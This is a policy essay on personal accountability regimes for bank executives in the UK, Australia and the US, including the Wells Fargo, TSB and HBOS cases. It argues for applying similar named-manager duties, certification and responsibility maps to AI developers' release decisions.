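| We have enough time to test a model properly. | Planned and actual days of testing |
| Executives see test results much as the testers would describe them. | Successive drafts of the summary |
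| Our leaders would delay a launch that mattered to revenue. | Past delays, and what each one cost |

A good finding would describe a pattern the company could change. For example, testers may send their doubts to a launch manager whose bonus depends on meeting the deadline, and the manager may cut them to one line. The company could fix this by letting testers write directly to the person who decides. If interviewees blamed this arrangement but the drafts showed that every doubt reached the executives intact, the team should drop the finding.

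The company would then need a reason to fix the fault. A capital add-on would have little effect on a developer with hardly any debt, but delays would hurt all developers. A supervisor could require an extra 30 days of testing before each new release, and the same wait before internal use, until the company had fixed the fault. Developers would dislike this more than a fine worth a few hours' revenue. However, a delay could punish a careful developer for candour while a rival outside the scheme went ahead, so the supervisor would have to treat problems that a company reported itself more leniently than those it had hidden. As the company made progress, the 30 days could fall to 15 and then to none, much as APRA halved Commonwealth Bank's add-on before removing it.

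## Making named managers answerable

A capital add-on or a forced delay punishes a company, but the executive whose decision caused the trouble may keep her job and bonus. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that this had been normal in British banking, where senior people avoided blame in two ways. Many said they had not known what their staff were doing. The Commission doubted that this ignorance was always accidental, because executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see. Those who had obviously known could say that a committee had made the decision. The Commission called this the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

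Both defences worked well for HBOS, the bank that dismissed Paul Moore and later collapsed. Regulators fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. He paid £500,000 in 2012 and objected that the regulators had investigated nobody else. Regulators never penalised either of the chief executives he had worked for.

Regulators already had a register of approved senior bankers at the time. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) explains that regulators could act against someone who had personally broken a principle of conduct or knowingly taken part in the bank's breach. The Commission complained that the checks worked mainly as an entrance test and that nobody at the top had clear responsibilities. A manager who knew little and shared every decision was therefore fairly safe from such action.

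### What the British regime requires

The UK's accountability regime, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers sound. It has five parts:

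1. Prior approval. A bank cannot appoint a chief executive, finance director, head of risk or chair until the regulators have approved that person. They can interview candidates and turn them down.

2. Statements of responsibilities. Each senior manager has a document listing what she answers for, and the bank keeps a map of how all the documents fit together. The regulators publish a list of responsibilities that a bank has to give to somebody, so it can't leave an awkward one unassigned.

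3. The duty of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her if she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. She does not need to have known about the breach.

4. Certification. Below the senior managers are people who could still do serious harm, such as traders and mortgage advisers. The bank itself has to check every year that they are fit for their jobs and give each of them a certificate.

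5. Conduct rules. Nearly all staff have to act with integrity, take care, and be open with regulators. Senior managers have extra rules, one of which requires them to delegate work only to suitable people and then to keep overseeing it.

At Wells Fargo, nobody in the central risk department was specifically responsible for sales practices until 2015. A map of managers' responsibilities would have exposed that gap, or at least forced the bank to name someone to fill it. Tolstedt's statement of responsibilities would presumably have covered how the branches sold accounts, and she could not have avoided responsibility by saying that managers in Arizona had set their own daily targets.

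In 2015 HM Treasury expected the regime to cover about 3,100 senior managers and 32,000 certified staff at 340 banks and large investment firms. Many of the later complaints about paperwork concern the certified staff.

### Who has to prove it

The Commission wanted a stricter version of the duty, under which, once regulators had successfully acted against a bank, the responsible manager would have to prove that she had taken all reasonable steps. Parliament legislated for a reversed burden of proof in 2013, with the support of the government and both regulators (Venkata, 2016, *A change of heart*). In October 2015, five months before the regime began, HM Treasury dropped the reversal and left the regulators to prove their case.

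The official reason was fairness to small firms. The government had decided to extend the regime to the whole financial industry, including about 17,200 investment firms and 42,000 consumer credit firms, most of them far simpler than a bank. Some credit unions relied on volunteer managers. HM Treasury thought reversing the burden of proof for such firms would be disproportionate, and it wanted the same rule for every firm.

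This is a good argument for protecting a volunteer at a credit union, but a poor one for protecting the head of a large bank. The regulators had already written lighter versions of other requirements for banks with less than £250 million in assets, so they could have done the same here.

The burden of proof matters most when records are thin. Suppose a manager says she phoned the head of testing about a fault, he doesn't remember the call, and neither made a note. If the regulator has to prove that she did nothing, she probably escapes, whereas under the Commission's rule, which reversed the burden, she would probably have lost. The current rule therefore gives managers slightly less reason to write things down. But the Commission's rule would also have caught honest managers who kept bad notes, and encouraged everyone else to write emails mainly for a future investigator to read.

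Parliament did keep another of the Commission's proposals, a criminal offence of reckless management with a sentence of up to seven years. It applies only if a manager's decision causes a bank to fail, and no one has yet been convicted of it.

### Australia's cuts to deferred pay

Australia began its regime with its largest banks in 2018. Hayne's royal commission recommended extending it, and the broader Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension trustees a year later. APRA runs it jointly with the country's markets regulator. Firms register their senior people instead of waiting for approval, and larger firms also file accountability statements and an accountability map. As in Britain, managers must take reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches and anything that would seriously damage the firm's soundness.

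The main difference is that the firm has to hold back at least 40% of a senior manager's variable pay for at least four years, and has to cut that pay if she breaches her duties. The cut is in proportion to the breach and can reduce the pay to nothing. An executive who earns A$2 million a year in bonuses would have A$800,000 held back each year, and about A$3.2 million at risk once four awards had built up.

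| | UK | Australia | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a senior post | Regulator approves the person | Firm registers the person | Regulator can object only at troubled banks |
| Main duty | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area | Reasonable steps to prevent listed breaches and threats to soundness | No unsafe practices or breaches of duty to the bank |
| Pay | Separate rules on deferral and clawback | Firm has to cut deferred pay after a breach | No finished rule |
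| Personal fine for failing in the duty | Yes, with no fixed limit | No | Yes |

In Australia, the firm's own board decides whether a manager failed and how large a pay cut is proportionate. Wells Fargo's directors had a similar power and were slow to use it. In 2020 the Australian government proposed personal fines of up to about A$1 million and then dropped the idea. An APRA investigation of Westpac under the earlier version of the regime ended in 2021 without finding a breach.

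Still, requiring directors to cut pay is probably better than only allowing them to. If they do nothing after an obvious failure, they put their firm in breach, and if they make the cut, they can tell an angry colleague that the law left them no choice.

### A small number of cases

According to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action nearly five years after the British regime began. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, wrote that the kind of case the regime's designers had in mind had yet to appear. Regulators have fined a few more managers since then.

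| Manager | Firm | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley | Barclays | £642,430 (2018) | Tried to identify an anonymous letter writer |
| Carlos Abarca | TSB | £81,620 (2023) | Did not make sure that a supplier was ready for a move to new computer systems |
| Iain Hunter | Wyelands Bank | £119,000 | Breaches of limits on large exposures, and poor records |
| Jes Staley | Barclays | About £1.1 million and a ban (2025) | Recklessly approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein |
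| Carlos Fuenmayor | BancTrust | £99,600 (FCA decision) | Did not tell regulators that American authorities had investigated and sanctioned him |

Three of the five cases concern what a chief executive did personally. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend towards punishing senior managers for withholding information from regulators. Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* reports that the case against him rested on negligence. These cases are worthwhile, but the Commission was more worried about managers who ran a department badly and claimed not to have noticed.

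Abarca's case is the closest to what it wanted. He was TSB's chief information officer in April 2018, when the bank moved its customers to new computer systems built by a sister company, SABIS. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that he had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* explains that the findings started from his statement of responsibilities, which covered the migration, the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's compliance with the rules on outsourcing. He therefore could not argue that the launch had been somebody else's job or a decision of the whole board.

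The PRA fined Hunter, but it publicly criticised Wyelands Bank without fining it because the bank was closing and short of money. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* notes that such cases are gradually clarifying what "reasonable steps" means, and that earlier ones mainly concerned internal reporting and checking other people's assurances.

### Does the threat change anything?

British regulators acknowledge that the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines, according to Latham & Watkins. The small number of cases could mean that managers have become careful, but it could also mean that regulators find the cases too hard to win.

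In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence, because a bank is unlikely to tell its supervisor that its managers have ignored the supervisor's main reform. Rundle thought that any improvement in culture was arguable, but that many senior managers had found it sobering to see their responsibilities set out clearly.

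Better evidence that personal exposure matters comes from 19th-century New England, where bankers could be personally liable when their banks failed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared bankers who married before and after changes in marriage law that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Those who married after the changes had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was stronger for men whose wives had brought more wealth to the marriage.

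The comparison is unusually clean because a banker's wedding date has little to do with how his bank lends. But men who married later were also younger on average, and a household's whole fortune is far more to lose than Abarca's £81,620. The study supports the general idea that liability restrains bankers, but it can't show that modest, rare fines do.

### Why Britain is cutting it back

In July 2025 the British government and regulators set out to halve the administrative burden of the regime as part of a plan for economic growth. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) gives the results of a consultation that drew 58 responses. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of yearly assessments that took up managers' time and added little. Several said the certificate had become a formality. Others complained about having to update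 a statement of responsibilities whenever someone covered for a colleague.

Most of the organisations that responded were financial firms and their trade associations, which would save money if the rules were reduced. Their complaints about cost are therefore more reliable than their judgement that the checks do no good. A minority warned that weaker certification could reduce individual accountability and make standards less consistent, particularly at small firms.

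A bill now before Parliament would remove certification from statute and let regulators decide what replaces it. It would also let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. The bill had passed the House of Lords and reached the Commons by late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks would help save firms £229.9 million a year (both figures are from EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*). That is about £1,650 per person if all of the saving came from certification.

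A manager whom a firm appoints by notification will still owe the same duties, though lawyers have warned that relying on notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The government is keeping the duty of responsibility while removing related paperwork, which suggests that ministers regard named responsibility at the top as the part worth keeping.

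### Wells Fargo's executives

The US has no regime of this kind, but its bank regulators can fine individuals and ban them from the industry. The OCC began using these powers against former Wells Fargo executives in January 2020, more than three years after the scandal broke.

| Executive | Role | Penalty from the OCC |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | $17.5 million and a lifetime ban |
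| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the branch division | $17 million and a ban |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | The division's risk officer | $10 million and a ban |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $7 million |
| James Strother | General counsel | $3.5 million |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | $1.25 million |
| Matthew Raphaelson | The division's head of planning and finance | $925,000 |

The OCC ordered the penalties for Russ Anderson and Julian in January 2025, after they contested its charges. Most of the others settled. The largest fines are far above any in Britain. Russ Anderson, Julian and Loughlin all had jobs that involved checking the business.

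Criminal law had a narrower reach. According to Public Citizen, American prosecutors sent roughly 1,000 savings and loan officers to prison in the 1990s but no senior banker over the crash of 2008. Tolstedt also avoided prison. After she pleaded guilty over the misleading memo to the OCC, a judge sentenced her in September 2023 to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. Her crime was concealing the sales problem from an official, not setting goals that half the regions would miss.

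### A fine of five years' pay

Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026), in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*, want to punish bad management itself, before it becomes fraud. They argue that American regulators seldom use their existing powers. The Federal Reserve, for example, can remove directors and officers for mismanagement but rarely does, and many supervisors see themselves as fire wardens more than police. Pay rules have also come slowly, and pay schemes that rely on tradable shares can't be used at most American banks, since only about 14% are publicly traded.

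One proposal would impose a civil penalty on executives whose negligence materially raises the risk of a bank's collapse. A collapse or near-collapse would start the process, leaving regulators little discretion over whether to act. The starting penalty would be five years' total pay, and three times that for gross negligence or crime. Companies would be banned from insuring executives against the penalty. The proposal's supporters prefer civil penalties to new crimes because they think a civil system would deter more of the ordinary carelessness that ruins banks.

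An executive on $10 million a year would face a penalty of $50 million. If a decision added $2 million to her pay but raised the chance of collapse by one percentage point, her expected penalty would be $500,000, and she would still gain $1.5 million on average. The risk would have to rise by more than four points before she lost money on average, or by more than about 1.3 points if the penalty were tripled. Even a one-point rise in the risk of a major bank's failure is very bad for everyone else.

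Penalties imposed only after a disaster are a weak deterrent against rare disasters, even when the penalties are large. The British duty applies to any breach of the rules, so regulators could penalise Abarca for a failure that TSB survived. An AI catastrophe would probably be rarer than a bank failure and harder to trace to one decision, so the British approach suits AI developers better.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and recruits

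Naming one person makes it easy to blame the wrong one. Regulators fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, but not its chief executive, and Peter Cummings of HBOS thought he was punished as a token. At an AI developer the obvious scapegoat would be the head of safety, who may advise on a release but seldom decides it. The best protection is a rule that responsibility follows power, so a person should not answer for a launch she cannot stop, and whoever overrules her should answer for doing so. The rule also helps the head of safety in an argument, because she can point out who will answer for the decision.

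The complaint about defensive paperwork is fair, but it applies mostly to certifying large numbers of junior staff and reporting trivial changes. A regime for an AI developer would need to cover perhaps ten or fifteen people. They would still write more notes to protect themselves, but more notes would have helped at Wells Fargo, where none of the witnesses who had been on a conference call could remember why they had deleted a figure.

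Some firms told HM Treasury that the prospect of personal accountability puts off international candidates, especially Americans. They also blamed slow checks and strict rules on bonuses, so it is hard to tell how much accountability alone deters them. Delays now seem to be a smaller problem, since the FCA decides 94.7% of applications within two months (FCA, 2026). An AI researcher could avoid a national regime more easily than a banker could, by moving to a rival elsewhere. A law could reduce that risk by covering any developer that sells its models in the country, wherever its managers live.

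Losing candidates can also help, because someone who would accept the job only if she never had to explain her decisions might be a bad choice for it.

### What AI laws ask of a named person

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how internal governance ensures that staff carry it out. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but only from the company. No executive has to sign the framework or answer personally for breaking it.

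An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Early drafts required signing under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024 after developers objected. The governor then vetoed the bill.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it attached no personal penalty to that role. The governor later negotiated a law closer to California's, with fines on the company. Illinois also places its audit duty on the company. New York gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already requires the chief executive and the head of information security at a New York bank to sign a yearly notice about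 the bank's compliance with its cybersecurity rules. The department could apply the same idea to AI if the legislature let it.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a named role, and it divides the work in a way familiar from banking. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under Commitment 8, a company defines, allocates and documents responsibility for the most serious risks, and reports assessments to its board or an equivalent body.

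| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | Board risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | The business |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | For example, a head of audit | Internal audit |

A company that signs the code therefore has to assign responsibility to particular executives and keep monitoring separate from research and products. But the code binds the company, not the executives. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the AI Act gives it no power to fine the person responsible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, xAI has signed the part that contains Commitment 8, and Meta has refused.

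None of these laws appears to make a named manager personally liable for a safety decision.

### A responsibilities map for one release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can work for hours on customers' computers without supervision. It will first use the model internally, and hopes to launch in ten weeks. A map for this release could look like this:

| Named person | What she answers for | Reasonable steps | Record |
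|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The decision to release, and any overruling of an objection | Reads the testers' own summary; asks what they had no time to test | Signed decision with objections attached |
| Head of research | The training run and use inside the company | Gets the model tested before staff give it access to internal systems | Dated approval for internal use |
| Head of safety testing | Whether the tests could have found the danger | Fixes the tests and pass marks before seeing results; reports doubtful results as doubtful | Test plan, and a list of what was left out |
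| Head of security | Protection of the weights and the sandbox | Pays outsiders to try to break in; fixes each hole they find or explains why not | Outsiders' report and the repairs |
| Head of product | The launch date, and the safeguards that customers get | Moves the date if testing overruns; checks that the model on sale is the one that staff tested | Log of date changes and who asked for them |
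| Head of operations | Monitoring, restriction and reporting after launch | Searches for misuse without waiting for complaints; rehearses a withdrawal | Time that the last rehearsal took |
| Chair of the directors' safety committee | Whether directors hear bad news, and how the company treats people who bring it | Meets testers without executives present; reviews dismissals of safety staff | Minutes of those meetings |

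The last row follows the Commission's proposal that a named director should answer for how a bank treats its whistleblowers. Each responsibility has only one owner, and the company should not make the same person responsible for both the launch date and the tests.

Ten days before launch, testers find that the model can complete 6 of 20 hacking tasks. The company's threshold for stronger safeguards is 10. The testers had allowed only one attempt at each task, so a colleague reruns the test with five attempts at each, and the model completes 9. A determined criminal would try more than five times. The head of safety testing asks for another week. The head of product refuses because the company has booked a launch event, and sends the chief executive a slide that reads "below threshold". The company launches on time, and two months later someone uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

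An investigator could consider each named manager separately. The head of safety testing reported both results, explained why the second was doubtful and asked for more time, so she probably took reasonable steps. The head of product would have to explain why an event mattered more than a week of testing.

The chief executive never saw the second result. Without a map, this would be her best defence. But her statement required her to read the testers' own summary, and she relied on a slide instead, so the investigator charges her with failing to know about the result. Abarca made a similar mistake when he accepted a supplier's assurance without enough evidence for it.

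The break-in could also happen when everyone has done their job well. If the testers had taken the extra week, found nothing more and said so, and the chief executive had read their summary, nobody should face a penalty. If a regime punished them anyway, managers would learn to avoid being named.

It will be harder to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps as developers let AI agents do more of the work. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, found that the British regime comes under strain when an AI system acts within set limits while people only monitor it. The responsible manager may be easy to identify, but she will struggle to show that she had meaningful control. The review calls for regulators to give more guidance on what counts as reasonable. If agents run most of a developer's safety tests, a sensible minimum would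 be for the head of safety testing to have people repeat a random sample by hand, and read the records of what the agents did as well as the scores they reported.

### What banks had that developers lack

Banks need a licence, and a British ban covers every firm that the regulators authorise, so it can end a banker's career. But if a government banned an executive from one AI developer, she could join another or start her own.

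Bank regulators also approve managers before they start. Wills's proposed licence for large training runs could provide the legal basis for this in AI, but it would be awkward to apply to founders. Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta and Musk controls xAI's parent, so a regulator who refused to approve either of them would be barring an owner from running his own company. British regulators have a partial answer, since they also vet anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank, but the founders of AI developers already own their shares.

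The lack of agreed standards is probably the most serious gap. An investigator can compare a bank manager's steps with capital rules, exposure limits, supervisors' guidance and what other banks do. Nobody has settled how many days of testing a new AI model needs, or how many attempts at a hacking task it should get during testing. An investigator could hold an AI developer's managers to the company's own safety framework, but that would reward companies for writing vague ones. She could also compare the managers with those at other developers, but all the developers might be careless.

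In 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio sets. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), the American judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A regulator could similarly fault AI developers for not running an inexpensive, well-known test, even if no developer runs it. This approach works less well for tests that don't exist yet.

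A law can make managers answerable for what they sign without requiring them to hold a licence or have a regulator approve their appointment. US law has done this since 2002 by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A legislature could similarly require an AI developer's chief executive to certify, before each major release, that the company ran the tests in its framework, that she has read the testers' summary, and that the public account of the results matches that summary.

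The cases against Tolstedt, Staley and Fuenmayor suggest that the authorities are better at punishing people who mislead them than people who manage badly, so a false certificate would be the kind of case they can win. But requiring certificates would not help them punish an executive who read an accurate warning, certified that she had read it, and launched anyway. Lawyers would also word the certificates carefully. For example, a chief executive could truthfully have signed Anthropic's statement that its research had not yet sped up "by a factor of 2".
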